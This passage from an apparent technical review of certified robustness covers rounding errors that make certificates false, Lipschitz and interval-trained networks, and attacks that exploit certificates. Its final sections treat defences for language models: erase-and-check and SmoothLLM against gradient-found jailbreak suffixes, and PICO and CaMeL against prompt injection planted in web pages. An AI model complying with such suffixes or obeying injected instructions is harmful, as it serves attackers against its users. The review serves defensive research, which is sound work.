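On MNIST, the altered network's accuracy was 98.33%, compared with 98.40% before the change, and the program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. A buyer who checked only the accuracy and the certificates would have seen nothing unusual. The counts of refuted certificates are lower bounds, because a better search might refute more.

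### Including the rounding error in the certificate

A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this. It limits the change in the margin in proportion to the distance between two inputs, while rounding can shift the margin by a fixed amount however close the inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant for the exact network and subtracts the rounding errors separately. For each competing class, the new check is

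**m̂(x) − L·ε − E(x) − E(ball) > 0**

Here m̂(x) is the margin that the floating-point program computes at x. E(x) bounds the difference between m̂(x) and the exact margin at x, and E(ball) bounds the same difference for every input within ε of x. The exact margin at x is therefore at least m̂(x) − E(x). Moving to another input x' in the ball lowers the exact margin by at most L·ε, and the margin the program computes at x' differs from the exact margin there by at most E(ball). If the computed margin at x is 0.8 and L·ε is 0.6, the certificate holds when both error bounds are 0.05, but not when both are 0.15.

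The error bounds come from a calculation that goes through the network layer by layer. Each layer can enlarge the error it receives, by roughly its spectral norm, and adds new rounding errors of its own. The new errors grow with the size of the values and with the number of terms in each sum. For a sum of n products, the relative error is at most

**(1 + u)^n − 1**

where u is 2^−24 in float32. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, this is about 0.018% of the total size of the products. In float16, a shorter format with u = 2^−11, it is about 350%, and the bound is useless. The formula holds for any order of addition, which removes the need to find the worst order. The method also checks that no number in the calculation can become too large for the format.

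The new certifier rejected every false certificate in Murray's collection. On the networks with altered weights, it certified nothing at the standard radii. The cost on unaltered networks depends strongly on the dataset:

| Dataset | Certified, rounding ignored | Certified, rounding included | With extra measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
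| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST (62 characters) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |

The last column uses a second run of the network in float64. The difference between the two runs shows the actual rounding error at x, which is usually much smaller than the worst case. The second run also gives tighter limits on the values inside the network. This method is practical before deployment, when an engineer has time to take these measurements.

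CIFAR-10 loses the most, even though the EMNIST network has the same design. The rounding bound grows with the size of the input (its ℓ2 norm plus the radius), while the L·ε term grows with the radius. Input size is about 207 times the radius for CIFAR-10, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. CIFAR-10 has more input values and a smaller radius, so its rounding bound is much larger relative to the L·ε term.

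DeepPoly, another floating-point method, lost more certified accuracy, which is the share of images both certified and classified correctly. Murray adapted its GPU version to float32 in a way that slightly understated the rounding error. On CIFAR-10, DeepPoly's certified accuracy fell from 41.26% to 3.00%, while that of Murray's method with measurements fell from 35.95% to 27.52%. DeepPoly had the easier task, because its ℓ∞ box lies inside the ℓ2 ball that Murray's method covers. DeepPoly adds an allowance for rounding error at every product, and these allowances multiply through the layers.

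Murray also replaced most of the slow exact arithmetic used to compute the spectral norms with float64 arithmetic, adding a proven allowance for its errors. This change reduces the preparation time for the CIFAR-10 network to 19.5 seconds.

The proof does not fully cover the running code. Murray checked the theory in the Rocq theorem prover, but the certifier is a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines, which nobody has formally verified. Its exact-arithmetic part reproduces the outputs of Tobler and colleagues' certifier, and Murray audited the new parts by hand. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks. The theory does not cover activation functions that themselves round, such as the sigmoid, or specialised hardware operations that combine several steps.

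TensorFlow, a widely used software library, replaces extremely small float32 numbers with zero, which breaks an assumption of the main theorem. Murray therefore ran the networks in his experiments with simpler code. He extends the theory to this behaviour in an appendix, but without a machine-checked proof.

### Smoothing and fixed-point networks

Randomised smoothing avoids part of the problem, because its theorem holds for any base classifier, including one that rounds. But the theorem assumes exactly Gaussian noise and exact addition, while a computer draws its noise from a finite set of numbers and rounds each sum. The set of possible noisy copies of x may therefore differ from the set for a nearby x'. A base classifier that reacted to the last digits of these copies could vote differently on x and x', however close they are. An ordinary network is unlikely to do this, but the theorem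 no longer rules it out.

The certified radius is also calculated with rounding. Murray cites Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), who showed that rounding can make a certifier report too large a radius, and found adversarial examples between the correct radius and the reported one. Rounding the radius down at each step prevents this overestimate, but the noise still isn't Gaussian.

In fixed-point arithmetic, the order of additions doesn't affect the result, provided that no total exceeds the format's range. The format stores every number as a whole multiple of one small step, such as 1/256, so addition works as it does for whole numbers. With 64-bit whole numbers, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 is 1 in any order. Products may still need rounding, but the error is at most a known fraction of a step. Because order doesn't matter, Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point networks as a possible way to achieve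 practically sound verification. The engineer has to convert the network first, which changes its outputs slightly. A proof about the original weights doesn't carry over, so the verifier has to analyse the converted network, including its roundings and possible overflow.

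## From certificates to the security of a deployed model

Before deployment, an operator can estimate how the model will perform by counting the certificates on labelled test images. At run time, a certifier can check each input as it arrives, but that input has no label, and an attacker may already have altered it.

### Certified accuracy as an estimate

Suppose a network classifies 10,000 test images, and 6,000 of its predictions are both correct and certified at radius ε. Its certified accuracy is then 60%. If the test images are independent draws from some source, this figure estimates how often the network will be both correct and certified on new images from the same source. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/10,000), or about 0.5 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to 61%. With only 500 test images, it would run from about 56% to 64%.

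*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) defines robust accuracy as the probability that a network classifies an input correctly and keeps that class under every perturbation up to ε. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

The confidence interval applies to one trained network, and training the same design again may give a network with a different rate. If developers test twenty networks on the same images and publish the best result, that result is probably a little too high, because the top network scored well partly by chance. The interval also assumes that future images come from the same source as the test images, which may stop being true when someone installs a new camera.

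A certified accuracy of 60% does not guarantee robustness on any future input, because each image needs its own certificate. It is only a forecast of how often the model will be certifiably correct on ordinary inputs. The forecast does not apply to an attacker who can choose which image to submit, since that attacker can look for one among the other 40%.

### Training with interval bounds

Ordinary training produces networks that are hard to certify and usually not robust. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary 56-layer network classifies a CIFAR-10 image with a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.07 is enough to reduce that margin to zero. A network trained for certification has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image. Developers therefore include the proof method in training to get useful certificates.

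With an interval-based loss, the software runs the interval propagation described earlier on every training image. This gives a lower bound on the correct class's margin over each other class, a quantity that *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) defines. The loss is low only if these lower bounds are high, so each training step adjusts the weights to make the proof easier.

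The two-input network from the first section shows how this can reduce accuracy. At ε = 1, the network is robust at (0, 0), but the interval bound on its margin there is too loose to prove it. The bound is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the loss is high. Training might compensate for the loose bound by reducing the second score from h2 to 0.7·h2. The bound becomes 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, and intervals now prove the guarantee. But at the input (1, −2), the scores change from 0.8 and 1 to 0.8 and 0.7, so the prediction changes from class 2 to class 1. If class 2 was right, the network makes a new error.

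Intervals can be computed quickly enough to use at every training step, and the network adapts to their looseness. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that all the recent leading methods for certified training are based on interval propagation. On the CIFAR-10 networks that Kaulen tested, certified accuracy was at most 66% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 and only about 35% at 8/255. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) leaves 8/255 out of its comparison of interval-based methods because Lipschitz-based methods clearly perform best at that radius.

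### Networks that cannot amplify a change

The layers of a Lipschitz-constrained network never enlarge the distance between two inputs. Each layer's norm is therefore at most 1, and the product of the norms does not grow with depth. The usual way to achieve this for ℓ2 distance is to make the weight matrices orthogonal, because an orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length.

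If the whole list of scores can move no farther than the input, one score may still rise while another falls, so their difference can change by up to √2 times the distance. The certified radius is therefore

**radius = margin/√2**

A radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, requires a margin of 0.2, and a radius of 1 requires 1.41. An ordinary network can increase its margins by scaling up its weights, which adds no robustness. An orthogonal network can't scale up its weights, so it has to move the decision boundary away from the training images. Training can encourage this by subtracting a fixed offset from the correct class's score before computing the loss, which is then low only if the original score exceeds every other class's score by more than the offset.

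A penalty in the loss can make the matrices nearly orthogonal, but then the Lipschitz constant is not exactly 1. Most methods instead calculate each matrix from unconstrained numbers, using a formula whose result is always orthogonal. This adds computation to every training step.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reduces this work by updating the orthogonal matrices directly. Each training step multiplies a matrix by a small rotation, approximated by the first few terms of a series. In two dimensions, with a rotation of 0.03 radians and three terms, the approximation lengthens a vector by about one part in ten million. After 100,000 such steps, the vector would be about 1% too long and the certified radii would be too large. LipNeXt therefore restores orthogonality at the end of each pass through the training data. Brau and colleagues point out that LipNeXt also trains in reduced precision,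 so whether the constant is valid depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

LipNeXt combines information from different positions by moving some of the features at each position to the neighbouring positions, which leaves the total length unchanged. It does not use attention, the operation that transformers use for this. Attention multiplies computed values together, so its sensitivity has no upper limit over all inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

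### Results in 2026

Hu and colleagues report these results for ℓ2 distance:

| Dataset and network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 256 million parameters | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% | – |
| The same with generated images | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 512 million, generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | – |
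| ImageNet, 2 billion, for radius 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, 2 billion, for radius 1 | 41.0% | – | – | – | 22.4% |

The two ImageNet networks are the same size, but the one trained for the larger radius is 16 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. The best earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison had 14.2% certified accuracy at radius 1 and 18.8% accuracy on unaltered images. LipNeXt is a large improvement, but it still misclassifies more than two in five unaltered ImageNet images. Randomised smoothing had already reached 37% certified accuracy at radius 1 in 2019, though it needs far more computation per image.

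A larger network is not always more robust. When LipNeXt was trained on CIFAR-10 without generated images, increasing it from 64 to 256 million parameters raised accuracy on unaltered images from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding images from a diffusion model to the training data raised the larger network's certified accuracy at that radius by 11.6 points, with no change in its design. On ImageNet, doubling the network from 1 to 2 billion parameters added 1.3 points of certified accuracy at radius 1.

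According to Brau and colleagues, each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy, so the number of images needed grows exponentially with the target accuracy. They also cite proofs that some Lipschitz-constrained designs can approximate any single-output function that obeys the same limit. This suggests that the designs are flexible enough in principle, and that finding good weights from limited data is a large part of the difficulty.

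Hu and colleagues give no accuracy under attack, so the robust accuracy of the 512-million-parameter network on the test images at 36/255 is known only to lie between 81.7% and 92.7%. The best attacked accuracy that Brau and colleagues quote for CIFAR-10 is 74%, for a network without certificates, but they don't state the norm or radius, so it can't be compared with the figures in the table. Training the 74% network took 300 million generated images and more than 10^21 arithmetic operations. A trend fitted to such results levels off at about 90%, and reaching that accuracy would take around 10^30 operations, about a billion times as many.

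### Clean inputs and received inputs

Researchers compute certified accuracy on clean test images, but a deployed system receives only an input x' and can't determine whether it is the clean input x or an altered version of x.

Cullen and colleagues object to the common description of a certificate as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. A certifier gives a lower bound on the distance from an input x' to the nearest input with a different predicted class. That nearest input may be an adversarial example if x' is clean and correctly classified, but if x' is itself adversarial, the nearest input may be one that the network classifies correctly. Clean and adversarial inputs can both have certificates, so a certificate does not show whether anyone has altered the input.

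They conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information an operator can act on. They also warn that the word "guarantee" may lead people to neglect other security measures, and call the likely result "security theater".

Their description of what a certifier measures is correct, but their conclusion about acting only on missing certificates is too strong, because a certificate at the received input can rule out a successful attack.

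### When an attack cannot have changed the prediction

Suppose the attacker can move an input by at most ε, and the certificate at x' has a radius of at least ε. The clean input x is within ε of x', so it lies inside the certified ball, where every input gets the same class. Therefore

**f(x') = f(x)**

Even if an attacker has altered the image, the system returns the class it would have returned without the attack. The operator doesn't need to know whether an attack took place to rely on this. Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate keeps the prediction constant if the attacker stays within the certified bound, but add that the prediction may still be wrong.

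In the earlier two-input network, class 2 wins only if x1 is above 0.8 and x2 is below −1.6. The clean input (1, −1.5) is in class 1 but close to the boundary. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.5 can move it to (1.5, −2), where class 2 wins. That point is only 0.4 from the boundary, so no sound certifier can issue it a certificate of radius 0.5. A system that requires such a certificate before answering would abstain. The attacker can't avoid this by choosing another point, because any class 2 point with a certificate of radius 0.5 must be more than 0.5 away from the clean input, which is in class 1.

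This reasoning also limits how many certified predictions can be wrong under attack. If the system accepts a wrong prediction at x', the network must already have been wrong at x. The 512-million-parameter LipNeXt network is wrong on 7.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, so an attacker limited to 36/255 can make the system accept a wrong answer on at most that share of the test set. The attacker may still get a mistake certified by moving a misclassified image from a point without a certificate to a point with one.

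For correct predictions, we need to know how much of the certificate survives the attack. With a Lipschitz certificate, moving the input by a distance d reduces the certified radius by at most d, as long as the class stays the same. An image with a clean radius of 72/255 therefore still has a radius of at least 36/255 after an attack of size 36/255. By this argument, the reported accuracies translate as follows for a system that accepts only predictions certified at 36/255:

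| Outcome under any attack of size up to 36/255 | Share of CIFAR-10 test images |
|---|---|
| The network's prediction is correct, certified or not | at least 81.7% |
| The system accepts a correct prediction | at least 68.6% |
| The system accepts a wrong prediction | at most 7.3% |

So at least 68.6/(68.6 + 7.3), or about 90%, of the accepted predictions are correct, whatever the attacker does within the limit. This result requires no labels at run time, but for future images it is an estimate, valid only if they come from the same source as the test images.

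The attacker can still cause refusals on up to 31.4% of the images. Even without an attack, 11.0% of the test images lack a certificate although the network classifies them correctly. A missing certificate is therefore weak evidence of an attack, but it is a reason to get a second opinion on the label.

On ImageNet, the same reasoning gives much less assurance. The LipNeXt network trained for 36/255 misclassifies 43% of unaltered images, so the limit on accepted wrong predictions is also 43%.

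### When the perturbation relation is not symmetric

The argument used the fact that if x' is within ε of x, then x is also within ε of x'. This holds for every norm ball with a fixed radius. It also holds for patches, because repainting the same region can restore the original image. It fails for some attackers, who can make changes that they can't undo.

Suppose an attacker can insert up to two words into a message but can't delete any. A certificate that covers all further insertions into the received message does not help, because the original message is shorter and not among them. The defender has to certify the prediction over the inputs from which x' could have come:

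**{z : x' is in B(z)}**

The defender's task is easier against this attacker, who inserts at most two words. A received message of 20 words has at most 211 possible originals, namely the message itself, 20 versions with one word removed and 190 with two removed. The defender can run the classifier on all of them. If they all get the same class, any insertions did not change the classification. By contrast, there are about 200 billion ways to insert two more words from a vocabulary of 30,000.

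The limit on the attacker's perturbation is harder to establish, because the system receives only x' and cannot measure its distance from the clean input x. The operator has to justify the limit from knowledge of the attackers. If the attacker creates an input from scratch, there is no x, and a certificate at x' does not show what the system would have done without the attack.

### Attacked images with large certificates

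Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, searched beyond the limit for altered images that still look natural but get the wrong class and a large certified radius. Their changes were smooth and mostly made areas of the picture lighter or darker. These changes are much larger in ℓp distance than the usual adversarial noise. They can still be hard to notice, though the evidence for this is mainly printed examples.

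For randomised smoothing, they compared the certified radii of attacked and natural images:

| Dataset | Noise level σ | Mean radius, natural images | Mean radius, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
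| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had larger certified radii on average at every noise level. On ImageNet, they had much smaller ones at the two higher noise levels, although the paper's text claims larger radii throughout. The ImageNet attack tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes for each image, so trying more classes might have produced larger radii.

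The attack also worked against networks trained with interval-based losses. For the larger CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, an average of 29% of natural images were correct and certified, while 33% of attacked images were wrong and certified. (The paper's text and table disagree about the results at 2/255.)

These attacks do not refute any theorem. A certificate at x' establishes that all inputs within its radius get the same class, and this held for the attacked images. Ghiasi and colleagues accept that the certificates are technically correct. Each attack had to move the image farther than the radius certified at its destination, because otherwise the clean image would have been inside the ball and had the same wrong class. In the small network, an attacker who can move by 1 can take (1, −1.5) to (2, −2.5), which has a true radius of 0.9. A certifier that checks a radius of 0.5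 will certify the wrong class there, because the attacker has moved farther than the 0.5 it assumes.

The experiment refutes the idea that a large certificate makes a label trustworthy when the attacker has no known limit. Cullen and colleagues suggest, only as a heuristic, that operators might use the radius to rank inputs by risk, because adversarial examples tend to lie near decision boundaries. The experiment weakens this suggestion too, since an attacker who aimed for large radii on CIFAR-10 reversed the expected ranking.

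### How certificates can help an attacker

An attacker can also use a certificate to rule out places to search. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that does this in two stages. While the prediction is still correct, the attacker can take steps longer than the certified radius, since every point inside that radius has the same class. Once the class has changed, a certificate at the adversarial example gives a distance the attacker can move back towards the original image while keeping the wrong class. In the small network, the certificate of 0.9 at (2, −2.5) lets the attacker move back by almost 0.9, which reduces the total change from 1 to just over 0.1.

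On smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers with σ = 0.5, the attack compared with projected gradient descent as follows:

| Attack | Success rate | Median ℓ2 size of successful attacks | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using certificates | 91% | 0.83 | 0.53 s |
| Projected gradient descent | 92% | 0.92 | 2.17 s |

The certificates made the attack about four times as fast and its changes about 10% smaller, but it succeeded no more often. On ImageNet with the same noise, it succeeded on 63% of images, compared with 82% for projected gradient descent. Its successful changes were smaller there too, but the two attacks succeeded on different sets of images, so the median sizes are hard to compare.

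The individual certificates remained valid. On CIFAR-10, the successful changes were typically 56% larger than the certified radius of the clean image. A defender can use the same attack to measure how much a better proof could increase the certified radius.

The practical danger depends on whether the attacker benefits from a smaller change, which helps an attacker who needs to avoid detection but not one who can submit any image. It also depends on whether the attacker has the network's weights. Anyone with the weights can compute the certificates, so hiding the certificates helps mainly against attackers who can only query the system.

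### The proposals for practice

Cullen and colleagues advise operators to keep the certificates secret and release only the predicted class. For a smoothed classifier, operators must also hide the vote shares, because anyone who knows those and σ can calculate the radius. This advice is easy to adopt and worthwhile when users don't need the radius. Secrecy can't be complete if the system visibly refuses uncertified inputs, because each answer or refusal reveals whether the radius is above the threshold. An attacker may also train a substitute network and attack that, though this takes more effort. Secrecy therefore only slows the search for attacks outside the certified ball, and the protection inside the ball does not depend on it.

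In the 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues ask how an organisation could use the radius in its wider security process, which may include other automatic checks and human reviewers. The LipNeXt figures suggest one sound use, in which the system acts automatically on predictions certified at the attacker's assumed limit and sends the rest to a person. That person would receive between 11.0% and 18.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Letting a large radius replace other checks would be unwise, since attacked images could have large radii too.

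They also want researchers to compare what bound-based methods, smoothing and Lipschitz certification each require in one framework, and cite the yearly verification competition as a model. That competition gives every tool the same network, which would not work here because smoothing builds a new classifier and Lipschitz certification needs specially trained weights. A fair test would fix the images, the perturbation set and the computing limit, and let each team bring its own network.

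Another proposal is for researchers to put certified radii in context, which they could do now with little work. A radius of 2 means little to someone who doesn't know how far apart the images in a dataset usually are. An ℓ2 change of 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each of the 3,072 values by about two thirds of one step out of 255. A change of 1 does about the same to an ImageNet picture of 150,528 values. Turning a 5 by 5 patch from black to white is a much larger change, 8.66. An operator who reads these figures next to the certified accuracy can see that the certificates don't cover attacks that use stickers.

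The case for open and audited certification software is even stronger because bugs and rounding have already caused false certificates. Cullen and colleagues point to OpenDP, a shared library for differential privacy (a method of publishing statistics without exposing individuals), where contributors check both the code and the proofs. Brau and colleagues report that when researchers formally verified a certifier for one family of Lipschitz networks, they found exploitable flaws in the original implementation.

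The warning about a false sense of security has less evidence behind it. Cullen and colleagues do not measure how operators interpret certificates or whether they drop other defences as a result, and they call for studies of such expectations. They consider the reply that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement, and answer that people may neglect other measures if they think the problem is solved. This is a plausible objection to how people describe certificates. A description that includes the attacker's limit, the error rate on unaltered inputs and the share of inputs without a certificate would answer much of it.

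## Guarantees for language models and agents

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. While a pixel value can change by as little as 1/255, the smallest edit to a text adds, removes or replaces a whole token. A small enough norm ball around an image keeps the right answer the same, but even a few edits to a text can change it. For example, adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

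Attackers also have little reason to keep their changes small. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) that people easily notice the gibberish that known attacks append to a harmful request, but a language model may still comply with the request.

The postcondition is harder to define because there is no agreed formula for "the response is not harmful". *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) assumes a function JB that returns 1 for an objectionable response and 0 for any other. To judge a response in practice, researchers search it for an opening such as "Sure, here's how", ask another language model, train a classifier, or ask people. These methods can disagree about the same response, so a proof that relies on one of them guarantees only how that method would classify the response.

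### Boxes and balls around embeddings

Language models convert text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers. Ordinary verifiers can handle a box or ball of embeddings, so some researchers certify regions of embedding space.

The competition's safeNLP benchmark works this way. As Kaulen and colleagues describe, one of its two small classifiers recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and the other concerns medical queries. The benchmark's designers built each problem in four steps:

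1. Take a sentence that belongs to the class.
2. Produce variants with the same meaning by changing characters and words and by asking a language model to rephrase it.
3. Convert every variant into a list of 30 numbers with Sentence-BERT, a separate embedding model.
4. Find the smallest box that contains all the lists.

The verifier then has to prove that the classifier assigns the right class to every point in the box. The proof doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, which runs before the classifier.

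In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) call the main weakness of this approach the embedding gap. Most points in embedding space are not the embedding of any sentence, so a verified region may contain few real sentences or none. Shrinking the region makes the proof easier but leaves even fewer sentences inside. Proofs succeeded more often for boxes built from variants than for plain balls, and the boxes also contained more new variants.

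A region can also contain sentences that don't mean the same thing as the original. Casadio and colleagues asked the language model Vicuna to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" It returned "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about being human. If both sentences fall inside a verified box, the proof guarantees that they get the same answer, which is wrong for the second.

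The gap also affects refutations, because a counterexample to a safeNLP property is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence an attacker could type.

Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, measured how far such a proof is from covering another prompt. They edited a network to remove one skill and keep another, then proved that the edit worked for every input in a region. On a small two-layer transformer, they proved the removal within a radius of 0.0091 in embedding space. The smallest single-token replacement moves the embedding by 2.94, about 324 times that radius.

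The ball around a prompt therefore contains no other prompt. A better verifier couldn't certify a ball large enough to contain one, because an attack broke the removal at a radius of 0.03, about a hundredth of the distance to the nearest other prompt. The certificate would be useful against someone who can add noise directly to the embeddings, but for an attacker who types text, it covers only the original prompt, which the operator could check by running the model once.

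For an even smaller transformer, Uddin and colleagues did cover every possible prompt. They let each position hold any weighted mixture of tokens, which includes every real token, and gave the problem to an exact solver. With sequences of six tokens and one attention head, the proof took 230 seconds. With eight tokens, the mixtures made the bounds too loose to prove anything. The skills, such as detecting whether a text contains more opening than closing quotation marks, also had exact definitions. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge that a proof of removal requires such a definition, and that real harmful abilities may not have one.

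### Erase-and-check

Kumar and colleagues avoid embeddings and define the perturbation set directly in tokens. For a harmful prompt P it is

**B(P) = {P + α : α has at most d tokens}**

where + means that the attacker appends α to the end. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and d = 20, this set has about 10^90 members. The postcondition is that the system labels the received prompt as harmful.

The proof needs no analysis of a neural network. As in the earlier example of inserted words, the defender can undo whatever the attacker added. The method, called erase-and-check, uses a safety filter, which can be any program that labels text as harmful or safe:

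1. Run the filter on the received prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again. Repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. If the filter flags any of these texts, label the received prompt as harmful.

Suppose the filter flags P, and an attacker appends seven tokens. After seven erasures, only P remains, so the filter flags it. The same argument holds for every suffix of up to d tokens.

Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify prompts and used it as one of their filters. On its own, it missed every harmful prompt after a gradient-based attack appended 12 tokens. With erase-and-check, the same attack can't succeed on any prompt that the filter flags in its original form.

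Attackers who can insert tokens elsewhere require many more checks:

| What the attacker may add | Checks for a received prompt of 100 tokens |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens, anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3 separate tokens, anywhere | 166,751 |
| Up to 6 separate tokens, anywhere | about 1.27 billion |

In the paper's tests with DistilBERT, checking a prompt for up to six separate tokens took 28 seconds on average. The test prompts must have been much shorter than 100 tokens.

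### What the filter contributes

Kumar and colleagues prove that erase-and-check detects attacked harmful prompts at least as often as its filter detects unaltered ones. They therefore only had to test the filter on unaltered harmful prompts to find the certified accuracy. Llama 2, a general language model instructed to act as a filter, flagged 92% of 520 prompts. DistilBERT flagged all 120 in its test set, though its true rate could still be about 97.5%. Its training and test prompts came from the same collection, so it may do worse on harmful requests from other sources.

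These percentages stay the same however many tokens the attacker may add. A larger d requires more computation and causes more false alarms, since a safe prompt passes only if the filter accepts every shortened version. "How do I kill a process in Linux?" is harmless, but one of its shortened versions is "How do I kill a". If a filter had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each text, 21 checks would produce a false alarm for 2% of safe prompts, and 1,811 checks for 84%.

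Errors on the shortened versions are not independent, because the versions resemble each other, and the measured results were much better than independence would predict. DistilBERT, which Kumar and colleagues had trained to accept shortened safe prompts, passed 98.3% of safe prompts when checking for inserted blocks of up to 30 tokens and 99.2% when checking for up to six separate tokens. Llama 2, which had no such training, passed 97% with up to 20 tokens erased from the end. Its accuracy fell faster when blocks could be anywhere, and those tests stopped at 12 tokens. The safe prompts came from ChatGPT, so they may be tidier than what real users write.

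A faster version checks a random 30% of the shortened texts. It caught over 90% of attacked prompts with suffixes of up to 20 tokens, but it has no certificate because it may skip the one text that equals P.

An attacker can also leave B(P) by rewording the request, translating it, or hiding it in a story longer than d tokens. The proof doesn't guarantee that the filter will recognise the new text. The guarantee also covers only the label on the prompt, so it doesn't limit what the model writes in reply to a prompt that passes.

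### Guarantees that rest on how attacks behave

The premise of erase-and-check is much easier to test than that of SmoothLLM, because it can be tested on ordinary harmful prompts before any attack exists, while SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on an assumption about the attacks themselves.

SmoothLLM adapts the voting of randomised smoothing to text. It makes several copies of the prompt, changes a share of the characters in each at random, and runs the model on every copy. A function called JB classifies each answer as jailbroken or not, and SmoothLLM returns an answer that matches the majority classification. Robey and colleagues had noticed that suffixes found by GCG, a gradient-based attack, are brittle. For some kinds of random change, altering 10% of the suffix's characters reduced the attack's success rate to below 1%.

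The SmoothLLM paper turns this observation into an assumption that the suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails exactly when at least k of the suffix's characters change. Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, of which 100 belong to the suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in each copy. With k = 6, the attack fails on a copy if at least six of the changes fall in the suffix, which happens with probability 97.8%. With ten copies, the chance that a majority of the answers are objectionable is below one in ten million.

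The calculation is correct, but its perturbation set contains only suffixes that stop working when k characters change. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who finds a suffix that still works after such changes, and a defender can't tell from a prompt which kind of suffix it contains.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters. The success rate fell gradually as they changed more characters, and it did not reach zero. For GCG on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

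**success rate ≈ 0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013**

This is about 30% with no changes and 4.4% with six, and it never falls below 1.3%. On this curve, no value of k satisfies the original assumption.

They propose a weaker one, in which an attack still succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes. With k = 6 and ε = 5%, each copy in the example defeats the attack with probability at least 92.9%. By their formula, a vote over ten copies then fails about twice in 100,000 attacks.

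This figure is too optimistic if ε is an average over many suffixes, because the formula is valid only if ε holds for each suffix separately. If every suffix survives 5% of random edits, the vote works as calculated. If one suffix in twenty survives nearly every edit and the others survive none, the average is also about 5%, but the vote almost always fails against the suffixes that survive. The defence then fails in about one attack in twenty, and more often if an attacker who knows this looks for those suffixes.

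Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who does not adapt to the random copies, and warn that their curves may not hold for other attacks or models. They note that PAIR, an attack that rewrites the request in ordinary language, would need a higher k. Their method gives a reasonable estimate of performance against known attacks, but it doesn't cover attacks that nobody has measured.

The assumption carries even more of the weight in PICO, a transformer design that Goertzel and Yibelo (2025), in *PICO*, propose against prompt injection, in which an attacker's text contains instructions for the model. The design encodes the trusted instructions S and the user's text U separately and mixes the results:

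**F = α·E(S) + (1 − α)·E(U)**

The gate α is a number between 0 and 1 that should rise towards 1 when U contains an attack. If the two encodings are never more than G apart, then F is at most (1 − α)·G from the trusted encoding. With G = 10 and α = 0.99, that distance is at most 0.1, so the attacker has almost no influence on F.

The first theorem assumes that the gate is this high for every adversarial input. A second theorem assumes instead that the gate's security signals detect an attack with a certain probability, and concludes that the protection works with at least that probability. Both theorems take the difficult part, recognising the attack, as given. The gate must also stay low for ordinary requests, or the model would ignore its users, so it has to be a nearly perfect attack detector. Goertzel and Yibelo call the results straightforward and concede that reality may not meet the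 conditions. Their case studies are hypothetical.

### CaMeL and limits on tool calls

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to send email or edit files. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, which limits the damage these instructions can do without having to recognise them.

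*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a design with three parts. A privileged language model reads the user's request and writes a plan, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes as a Python program. A quarantined language model reads the untrusted data and has no access to tools. An interpreter runs the plan, records where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before every tool call.

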